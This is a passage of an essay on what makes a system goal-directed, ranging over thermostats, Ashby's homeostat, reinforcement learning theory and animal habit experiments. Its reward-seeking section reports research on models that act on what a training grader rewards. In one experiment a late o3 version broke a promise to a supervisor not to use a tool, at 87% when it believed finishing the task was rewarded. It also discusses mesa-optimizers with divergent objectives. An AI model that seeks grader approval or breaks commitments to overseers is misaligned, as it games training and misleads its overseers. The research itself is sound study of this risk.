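Some systems have an internal signal that evaluates their condition without comparing it with a reference value. With a target of 20 °C, the error signal is +1.5 when the hall is at 18.5 °C and −1.5 when it is at 21.5 °C. The controller uses the sign to decide whether to add heat and the size to decide how much. If the controller instead receives only a comfort score, which falls by one point for every degree away from 20 °C, both temperatures score −1.5. The controller then has to change the heat and observe the score to find out whether more heat would help.

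This comfort score is a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training AI systems, such signals gradually change the system's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Many of these methods derive an error signal from the reward. The temporal-difference error is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *s* is the state the system was in, *s*′ the state it has moved to, and *r* the reward it received on the way. *V* is its estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

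Suppose that a model of the lever-pressing rat assigns the value 6 to having pressed the lever and 8 to hearing food drop into the tray. With *γ* = 0.9 and no reward yet, the sound produces an error of

*δ* = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2.

Things are going better than the model predicted, so it raises its estimate for the first state, perhaps by a tenth of the error, to 6.12. If the food is then worth only 5 and the trial ends, the error is 5 + 0 − 8 = −3. The error is negative even though the reward is positive, because the estimate of 8 was too high.

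Something similar seems to happen in animals' brains. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes 1997 work by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which animals received juice after pressing a lever when a small light came on. The firing rates of dopamine neurons in the midbrain reflected the difference between the value the animals expected and the value they got.

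The temporal-difference error has a size and a sign, like the heater's error signal, but it measures how wrong a prediction is. An animal that correctly expects to go hungry has an error of zero. Learning reduces the error by correcting the estimates, which can happen without improving the animal's situation. Finding an error signal inside a system is therefore not enough to conclude that the system's goal is to bring that signal to zero.

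### Whether reward is the goal

The reward itself is a more natural candidate for the goal, but a designer may succeed in expressing a goal as a reward and still train a system that pursues something else. The "reward hypothesis", which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe as a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, holds that all goals can be well thought of as the maximization of a reward signal. Even if this is true, it concerns how to express a goal, not which goal a trained system pursues.

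The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward should not be expected to become the goal of the system it trains. The argument is easiest to follow in one of the simplest training rules. After the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, the rule changes its parameters *θ* by

Δ*θ* = *αr* ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, ∇ log *π* is the direction of change that makes the action more probable, and *α* sets the size of the step. The reward *r* appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly training reinforces whatever computation produced the action, and that computation need not have had anything to do with reward.

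The heater stops responding to the weather as soon as it loses its error signal, but a trained policy usually keeps working without its reward signal, because training used that signal only to change the parameters. The policy's behaviour can also differ from what its designers meant to reward. During training in a video game, one system was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

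The argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but leaves open the possibility that it could. A language model's training data may include a great deal about how developers train language models. An automated process, the grader, scores the model's answers during training. If the model infers which answers the grader will score highly and gives those, training will reinforce that way of choosing answers too.

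### Experiments on reward-seeking

As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. However much reward a model earns, they call it reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

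Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents might say that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models responded to the preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate a described response. If the first copy then used double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

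The second authority was necessary because models tended to apply a belief about one authority to others. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership favoured it too.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

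They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the latest version had a stronger tendency to side with the grader than the earliest, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

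Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

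In each condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's rate was 87 per cent, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

These results are good evidence that training made the late version's behaviour depend more on what it believed about its grader, but they do not show that the reward signal had become its goal. In the tests, a stored belief about what earns approval guided the model, which fits Okasha's idea of an internal representation better than the idea of a goal as a signal. The definition is meant to cover both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

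Training by reward does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Diversity in training may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without considering it. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a habit suited to one task helps only on that task. In the model, reasoning about reward can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is initially, the more diverse training must be.

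Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups, and hope such measurements will let researchers test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Differences in how varied their training was could explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the failed replication did not test this explanation.

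### Comparators without control and control without comparators

The criterion has to require that the error signal produces action that reduces the error, because having a comparator is not enough for pursuing a goal. If someone unplugs the heater, the thermostat still has a reference value and detects the error, but it no longer controls anything. A thermostat with reversed wiring also has a comparator, but it makes the error worse.

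A thermostat meets this requirement, though it is little more than a comparator with a switch. In a common design, a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact, and a dial sets how far the strip must bend. The error signal indicates only whether the room is too cold. Under Powers's theory, the thermostat has a goal in the same sense as a person does, but a person has many more control loops, arranged in levels. Anyone who thinks a thermostat has no goal needs a stricter criterion.

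Watt's governor is a harder case because it controls the engine's speed without an explicit error signal. The philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted it in 1995 with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, subtracts it from the desired speed and calculates how far to move the valve. In Watt's device, the spinning arms move the valve directly, without any of these steps. An engineer can describe the governor with an equation that contains a reference speed, but no part of the machine holds that value. The reference speed depends on the weight of the balls, the lengths of the rods and how they are connected.

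One response is to define an error signal as any physical quantity that varies with the deviation and acts to reduce it. The governor then has an error signal, but so does the marble, since the force on it grows with its distance from the bottom of the bowl. Requiring a separate signal for the reference value excludes the marble, but it also excludes the governor and the float valve in a toilet.

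A better way to distinguish the governor from the marble is by the source of power. The governor's arms only move a valve, and steam drives the engine, whereas the force that depends on the marble's position also moves the marble. This test counts the governor as goal-directed and excludes the marble, but using it means giving up the idea that the goal is a value stored in the system.

Feedforward control raises the opposite problem, since a system may store a goal but never check whether it has reached it. For example, a hall's heater might respond only to an outdoor thermometer. When the weather turns 10 degrees colder, it adds 10 degrees of heat and the hall stays at exactly 20 °C, so it does better than the feedback loop on the first four steps of Powers's test. But it cannot detect an open window, so an observer has to try several kinds of disturbance before drawing a conclusion. On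 Powers's theory, this heater has no goal because it senses only the outdoor temperature, which it does not control.

On Okasha's proposal, the answer depends on how the heater works out its output. One version stores the number 20 and subtracts the outdoor temperature from it. Another looks up the output in a table filled in by an installer, with 15 degrees of heat for an outdoor temperature of 5 °C, 25 degrees for −5 °C, and so on. Both versions produce the same heat, but only the first contains anything that plausibly represents the goal state. Lowering the indoor temperature by 2 degrees requires changing one number in the first version and every entry in the table in the second. A trained neural network might resemble either version, and its behaviour in familiar conditions would not show which.

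## Goal-directedness as selection by trial and error

A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship can correct its course, but if it runs into a sandbank it keeps steering towards the sound, because nothing inside it responds to the failure. Several writers regard the ability to give up a failing method as the mark of pursuing a goal in a fuller sense. On their view, a system has to vary what it does, and the results have to determine which variations it keeps.

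### Bacteria, maggots and *Stentor*

The *E. coli* in Lee and McShea's study kept a heading for longer when it led up the chemical gradient. Segall, Block and Berg found in 1986 that a bacterium tells whether it is moving up the gradient by, in effect, comparing the concentration over the last second or so with that over the previous three seconds. Like the comfort score in the heated house, the resulting signal indicates whether conditions are improving, but not which direction to take.

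Trial and error here selects only the cell's heading. The rule linking tumbles to concentration stays the same, so a cell with the rule reversed would keep swimming away from its food.

Maggots of the fly *Lucilia sericata* crawl away from light and find its direction by swinging their heads from side to side. In *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, Staddon describes how an experimenter can reveal this method by turning on an overhead lamp whenever the maggot swings its head one way and turning it off when it swings the other way. The maggot then crawls toward the side on which the lamp was off, although the lamp is directly above it.

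A second lamp that shines only when the maggot faces the darker end can even drive it towards the brighter end. The maggot's situation seems to improve from moment to moment while getting worse overall, and it cannot detect the overall decline because it has no long-term memory. Staddon considers the process similar to trial-and-error learning but much simpler.

*Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube, reacts differently to the same stimulus depending on which reactions have already failed. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings on what it does when grains of red dye drift onto it. At first it carries on as normal. Then it bends to one side, and if the grains keep coming, it briefly reverses the current of water that brings them. If that fails too, it contracts into its tube for about half a minute. When it comes out and meets the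 dye again, it skips the earlier steps and contracts at once. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it breaks loose and swims away to make a new tube.

### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain how such changes come to suit the circumstances. Di Paolo (2006) notes in a lecture on Ashby's work that Ashby did not allow purpose as an explanation. He started from what he called essential variables, such as body temperature, which an animal must keep within limits to survive. Ordinary feedback may be enough to keep them there. But if a variable nears its limit, something in the animal changes abruptly, producing a new pattern of behaviour. If the new pattern also drives a variable towards its limit, another change follows, and the changes stop only when a pattern keeps the variables within limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

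Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show that selection by trial and error works. Each of its four units carries a pivoted magnet, and the angles of the magnets represent the essential variables. Each unit puts out a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. The current passes through components that set its strength and direction, then flows to the other three units and pushes on their magnets. Depending on the settings of these components, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or move further and further from it, as each deviation causes a larger one.

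When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit steps to the next of 25 positions, which changes the feedback connections. Ashby took the values at these positions from a table of random numbers, so the new setting doesn't depend on how the old one failed. The switch steps every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

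In one test, Ashby used a single unit connected to itself and reversed a connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed it.

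Ashby contrasted the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. Like the thermostat with reversed wiring, the autopilot would make every error worse "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll, but only until the roll became large enough to trigger a new setting.

The homeostat's goal state, if it has one, is a range of values that depends on where its limits lie. Ashby speculated about a mobile version with limits set so that it would seek bright places. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) describes a robot based on this idea, whose goal is to stay within range of a light.

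Misplaced limits can lead the system to "seek an inappropriate goal", as Ashby put it, or to stay passive when it is in danger. He compared this to the case of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. The method also fails if a single wrong move is fatal, because the system changes only after things have started to go wrong.

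The homeostat meets the criterion of trial-and-error selection only in a minimal form. It tests only whether the magnets are within the limits, so it cannot select a better setting over an adequate one. It also does not store settings that worked before, so if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it usually has to start its search over when the first one returns.

### Why partial successes matter

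A larger homeostat would take far too long to find a stable setting. Suppose that each setting has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that finding one that is stable in a single environment takes a second on average. Finding one that is stable in three environments at once would then take 100 seconds, and finding one that is stable in twenty would take 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3.2 billion centuries.

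Ashby showed how much depends on whether the system can keep its partial successes. Suppose that *N* variables have to become stable, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any second. If all of them must succeed in the same second, the average wait is

*T*₁ = 1/*pᴺ*.

If they can succeed one after another, with each keeping its success while the next is still searching, it is

*T*₂ = *N*/*p*.

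With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = ½, *T*₁ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. *T*₂ is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes (the book gives 8 minutes, which does not follow from the formula). If all the variables search at the same time and each keeps its own success, the number still unstable halves every second, leaving only about one after ten seconds.

The saving depends on the parts being independent enough that a change in one does not undo progress in another. A learner driver's actions lack this independence, so changing gear makes the car veer towards the pavement. But an animal made of wholly separate parts could not coordinate them. Ashby concluded that a brain needs partial and temporary connections, and spent much of the rest of the book on such systems.

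### Ladders of selection

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to every gain in knowledge, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to preserve those selected. Blind variations need not be random. For example, a radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon is blind because its path does not depend on where the ships are.

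Campbell's main addition was that one selection process can stand in for another. An animal that can see a cliff can detect the drop without falling off. Vision is a safer test of the terrain than moving, and it evolved because its results usually agreed with those of moving.

One objection is that people don't search blindly when they solve problems. A chess player, for example, considers only a few sensible moves. Campbell replied that whatever makes a guess better than blind is knowledge from earlier rounds of variation and selection. This may be true, but it makes the theory a poor test of whether a particular system is selecting anything now, because even a thermostat embodies the results of its designers' earlier trials.

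In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes four levels of selection by trial and error. Darwinian creatures have behaviour that is fixed at birth, and natural selection eliminates those whose behaviour is unsuitable. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. This adds selection within a single life, but a creature may die from its first mistake. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad one without risking their lives. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools from their culture, including words, which improve both the ideas they generate and the ways they test them.

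Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery proposed a different ladder in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), building on definitions that Ackoff had published the year before. These are its main steps:

| Type of system | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | React to each event in one fixed way, with the different reactions all producing the same state | A heating system with a thermostat |
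| Goal-seeking | Respond to the same event in different ways until it produces a certain state | An electronic rat that turns a different way each time it meets a wall in a maze |
| Purposive | Pursue different goals of a common kind, with the circumstances fixing which one | A computer with programs for winning at several games |
| Purposeful | Change its goal while circumstances stay the same | A person |

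Varying the response is not enough for the second step. Some enemies in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* also turn round whenever they walk into something, and Tomasik (2014) compares them to a bouncing ball. The electronic rat differs because it stops varying its behaviour when it reaches the exit.

Dennett's steps differ in where the testing happens, while Ackoff and Emery's differ in what the system can vary, first its responses and then its goals, so the two ladders can rank the same system differently. A chess program that examines thousands of positions before each move resembles a Popperian creature, but it cannot change its single goal. A system on a higher step may also lack the abilities of a lower one. For example, a chess program with a fixed, handwritten way of scoring positions never learns from its games. Even the lower steps are disputable. Ackoff classed systems with automatic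 pilots as goal-seeking, whereas Ashby used the autopilot as his example of a device that cannot give up a failing response.

### Learning and minimal agency

Unlike the homeostat, the lever-pressing rat learns which response leads to which result. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) uses this kind of learning to separate the simplest agents from everything else. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour a system has learned to produce in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with something in the environment. For example, a bird that has learned to eat red pellets is acting when it pecks at them, because it has learned to peck when its visual system is in a state that correlates with red pellets.

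Butlin objects that this account counts AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, as goal-directed. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity followed a pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, but it does not seem to be pursuing a goal. Its training was supervised, which means the training signal gave the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

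In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward signal, and its action affects the situation it faces next. Imagine a rat with two levers. The left one delivers food worth 1 and ends the trial. The right one delivers nothing but opens a door to a room with food worth 5. If later rewards count for nine-tenths as much at each step, pressing the right lever is worth

0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

At first the rat assigns no value to the right lever. Once it has found the food, its estimate of the room's value rises, and on later visits this raises its estimate of the lever's value. It ends up pressing the right lever because doing so makes it possible to get the food. Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value", and argues that a system is an agent if and only if some of its outputs result from learning with this sensitivity.

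His criterion includes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It excludes a robot programmed to take an efficient route through a maze, because the robot did not learn the route. It also excludes most systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever does not change the situation they face next. The homeostat probably fails the criterion too, since it stores no information about which outputs lead to which results.

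Dennett asked why Dretske's theory required learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection between a state and a response. Butlin answers that without this requirement thermostats and plants would count as agents, and that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it. He grants that a full defence would need more.

The more serious objection is that the criterion depends on a system's past. Someone could record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin accepts that DQN would be an agent and its mimic would not, but replies that the two produce the same outputs for different reasons. Instrumental value shaped DQN's learning directly, but it affected the mimic only through the choice of training examples. He adds that accounts based on what happens inside a system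 when it acts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

This reply explains how the two networks came to behave alike, but accepting it has a serious drawback. If both training processes produced exactly the same network, no examination of the two systems could show which was the agent, and both would succeed and fail in the same situations. Someone has a reason to care about the difference if they want to know how a system came to have its policy, but not if they want to know what it will do next.

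### Where the selection happens

Selection can happen before a system acts, while it is acting, or in an internal search before each action. These processes are often nested. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes many systems as having a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, that trains and constrains a faster inner one. The outer process is inefficient, but it tests behaviour against reality and so can correct the inner process when it is misguided.

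A system can be the product of selection without doing any selecting itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer on this definition because it searches for good network parameters, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

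Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for options that score well on some objective. That objective is one that led to good performance in training, but it may differ from the objective used to select the model. They compare this to evolution. Plants mostly follow rules that natural selection has already tested, but people also search for ways to reach their own goals. Some choose not to have children, even though this does nothing to spread their genes.

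This definition excludes the thermostat and the homing torpedo, however well they work. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people call both selection and control optimization, and that the definition covers only selection. In selection, a process can try any option, receives feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. In control, the system takes a single path through the world, and every step affects which options remain. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile may use a simple model of where its target is going, but if it calculates its course from a formula instead of comparing alternatives, it has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

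A chess program combines the two by searching through imagined games, in which it can take moves back, to control the course of a real game, in which it cannot. Demski regards this as the best way known to build a powerful controller, but suspects that systems start to resemble agents before they reach that point. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that an internal search may achieve nothing in the real world if it relies on a wrong model of that world.

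The homeostat has features of both selection and control. It goes through a set of possible settings, as a selection process does, but it tries them out on the real magnets, so an aeroplane under its control might crash before it reached a good one. Demski treats the slot-machine problem as control for a similar reason, since each bad choice has real consequences. He is not satisfied with any of his ways of distinguishing selection from control, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

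### Systems that have stopped learning

Engineers often train a network until it performs well and then freeze its parameters. Butlin holds that such a network is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But if a system must be able to select now, most such networks don't qualify. If someone swapped left and right on the controls of an Atari game, a version of DQN that was still learning could eventually recover, while a frozen one would go on making the same wrong moves, like the autopilot with reversed connections. A frozen network that searched through possible moves before acting would still be selecting, but only among consequences predicted by a model that was now wrong.

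A language-model agent might regain the ability in another way. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, but it reads a growing record of its past actions, and this record can change what it does next. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models their earlier answers to a task with a numerical score for each. The answers improved as the record grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were doing a form of reinforcement learning without any change to their parameters.

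Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether a language model that improves after seeing its scored attempts does so because of the scores. One model repeatedly attempted programming problems and simple science tasks, and did clearly better when it could see its earlier attempts. It did almost as well when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, and about as well when the scores were random or missing.

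A further test gave six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each problem and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it had without the earlier attempts. In 133, it improved but did at least as well with random or reversed scores as with true ones. In the remaining 14, it improved and did best with true scores.

The models seem mostly to have imitated what they saw. When one model saw ten earlier programs for a problem, without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3 to 34.3 per cent. The table shows how often it reproduced the worst and the best of the ten:

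| What the model saw | Reproduced the worst program | Reproduced the best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |

True scores moved both figures in the right direction, so there was some selective retention. But simply showing the model a bad program still made it more likely to write that program again.

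These results count against treating every improvement within a task as trial-and-error selection, but they do not show that language-model agents cannot do it. The six models were small or mid-sized, and the feedback in the programming tasks was only a number. In practical use, an agent often gets an error message that describes what went wrong, which is more like an error signal than a reward signal.

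The selection can also take place in the software around the network. *TextualRL* (2026) describes a method that compares a frozen model's attempts at the same task, proposes changes to the text that guides the model, and keeps the changes that do well in a separate check. In tests on five models and six sets of tasks, it achieved a higher average for every model than the methods it was compared with. The combined system of network and revising software can change its strategy in a lasting way while the software keeps revising, although the network alone still cannot.

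## Goal-directedness as acting on a represented outcome

A rat that has learned to press a lever may press it because it expects food, or merely because food has strengthened its response to the sight of the lever. Psychologists who study animals call only the first goal-directed. They require a goal-directed action to depend on the outcome's current value to the animal and on the animal's knowledge that the action produces that outcome.

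This criterion excludes an insect's flight towards light, which biologists such as Mayr counted as goal-directed. Okasha points out that the psychologists' concept matches a narrower category in Mayr's scheme, "purposive" behaviour, which Mayr thought was common in mammals and birds.

### Tolman's case for purposive behaviour

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. A cat could get out by working a device such as a string or lever. At first it clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until something happened to work, but over repeated trials it escaped faster and faster. Thorndike explained this by his law of effect, which holds that desirable consequences strengthen a response in the situation where it occurred and undesirable ones weaken it. Blaisdell (2017) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that, on this theory,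 the cat learns only to connect the box with the response. The escape and the food strengthen that connection, but the cat does not learn that the response produces them.

Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that expectations of an outcome drive an animal's actions. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash and on the tenth run found sunflower seed, which they like less. On the eleventh run they were slower than before, and slower than rats that had only found sunflower seed. The second difference is hard to explain by the law of effect, since nine rewards of bran mash should have strengthened their running at least as much as sunflower seed strengthened the other rats' running.

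In 1930 Tolman and Honzik compared three groups of rats in a maze of 15 linked junctions, counting each dead end a rat entered as an error. One group found food at the end on every trial and made fewer and fewer errors. Another never found any. The third found none for ten trials, then found food on the eleventh, and on the twelfth it made about as few errors as the group that had always found food. These rats had apparently learned the layout without any reward, and used what they knew once there was food to reach.

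Blaisdell sees a weakness in experiments where rats encounter the new outcome in the maze itself. The outcome could have changed their responses directly through the law of effect, even if the change was very quick. A better experiment would change the outcome's value without letting the rat discover the change by performing the action.

### Devaluing the outcome

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling goal-directed actions from habits. The goal criterion, which concerns something like a desire, requires the action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The instrumental criterion, which concerns something like a belief, requires it to be sensitive to the causal relation between action and outcome.

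Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the first of these. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then gave an experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with a mild toxin away from the lever. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

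In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Because the lever delivered no food in this test, no rat had pressed it and received something disgusting, so the law of effect does not predict a difference. Illness alone cannot explain the difference either, since the control rats had also been ill. Further tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

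Colwill and Rescorla showed in 1985 that the effect is specific to one action. Their rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After the researchers paired one of these foods with a toxin, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food but kept up the other. Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result in 1998 without making any rats ill, by letting them fill up on one of two flavoured solutions for an hour before the test.

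A rat can fail the devaluation test even if it isn't acting from habit. Blaisdell notes that devaluation usually affects lever pressing only if the rat has tasted the food again since the treatment, and that some early experiments failed because the rats had no chance to do so. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) note in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without this experience seem not to know what the solution is worth to them when thirsty, so their unchanged behaviour does not show that they have no goal.

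### Breaking the link between action and reward

To test the instrumental criterion, researchers leave the outcome as desirable as before and change whether the action produces it. A common measure of the link is

Δ*P* = *P*(reward | action) − *P*(reward | no action).

If a rat has a 20 per cent chance of a pellet in any second when it presses and none when it does not, Δ*P* is 0.2. Adding a 20 per cent chance of a free pellet in seconds when it does not press reduces Δ*P* to zero, although the chance of a pellet when it presses is unchanged.

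Rats press a lever less when they also get free pellets, which could be because they are busy eating. Colwill and Rescorla controlled for this in 1986 by giving rats a lever and a chain that earned different foods. When one of the foods also came free, the rats did less of the action that earned it and kept doing the other as before. This suggests that they knew which action produced which food. But free pellets may also make a rat tire of pellets, in which case part of the effect is a kind of devaluation.

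A harsher procedure, called omission, makes Δ*P* negative. Holland (1979) played a tone before delivering food, but withheld the food if the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats came to approach the tray anyway. Their approach lost them the food, even though it looked like an attempt to get it. Blaisdell classes the approach as a Pavlovian response, which the tone triggers because it signals food, regardless of what the approach achieves.

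### How an action becomes a habit

In 1908 Carr and Watson shortened an alley in a maze that their rats knew well, and the rats ran into the end wall. Lever pressing can become similarly automatic. After long training, a rat may keep pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat, at the same rate as a rat with no aversion to the pellet. This press looks the same as a goal-directed one, but there is evidence that the two differ in the brain. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that control passes during training from one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, to another.

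Dickinson argued in 1985 that when an action becomes a habit depends on whether the animal still experiences a correlation between how much it does and how much it gets. The number of repetitions does not settle the timing. Suppose a lever delivers one pellet for every ten presses. A rat that speeds up from 20 to 40 presses a minute then gets four pellets a minute instead of two. If the lever instead delivers a pellet for the first press after a delay averaging 30 seconds, the rat gets nearly two pellets a minute at either speed. Habits do form faster under the second kind of schedule.

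Bouton and his colleagues found that habit formation also depends on how predictable the reward is. Their rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once they had an aversion to the pellets, whereas about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is available continuously. About half the tones in this procedure passed without a pellet. When every tone brought at least one, a habit formed, although a comparison group with the same number of rewarded presses remained goal-directed. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is certain. When the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, however, habits formed whether or not it always led to food, so predictability is not the only factor.

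Habits are also reversible. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a rat's pressing sensitive to the value of the food again. Extended training therefore seems to suppress what the rat knows about the outcome without erasing it. Sorting animals into those that have goals and those that do not is misleading, because the same rat can press the same lever as a goal-directed action one week and out of habit the next.

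### The search for habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long practice had the same effect on people in a laboratory experiment. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits by extra training, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment. In one of the others, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist, and another pedal for the other wrist. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants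 so. Anyone who kept pressing the pedal for that wrist would be acting out of habit, but the longer training did not make people more likely to do this. Thirty-three trials is little practice beside the hundreds of rewarded presses in the rat experiments, though that objection has less force against the three-day studies.

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues later tried to repeat the 2009 experiment and also found no effect of extra training. In both studies, most participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, however long they had trained. Both teams suggested that the task created habits so quickly that a single day of training was enough.

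*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of these participants still wanted the snack because they knew nobody would make them eat it on the spot and they could save it for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and told participants after training that one of the two would now lose them money. Participants with one day of training and those with three both sharply reduced their presses for that item. A statistical analysis placed 40 of the 52 people with three days of training in the group that adjusted most, but only 31 of the 55 with one day, whereas the theory of habits predicts less adjustment after longer training.

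People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued item as less unpleasant, with a correlation of 0.32. The two snack experiments showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are too low for failed devaluation to explain all the differences between people, but high enough to make it unsafe to call someone's behaviour habitual just because it did not change.

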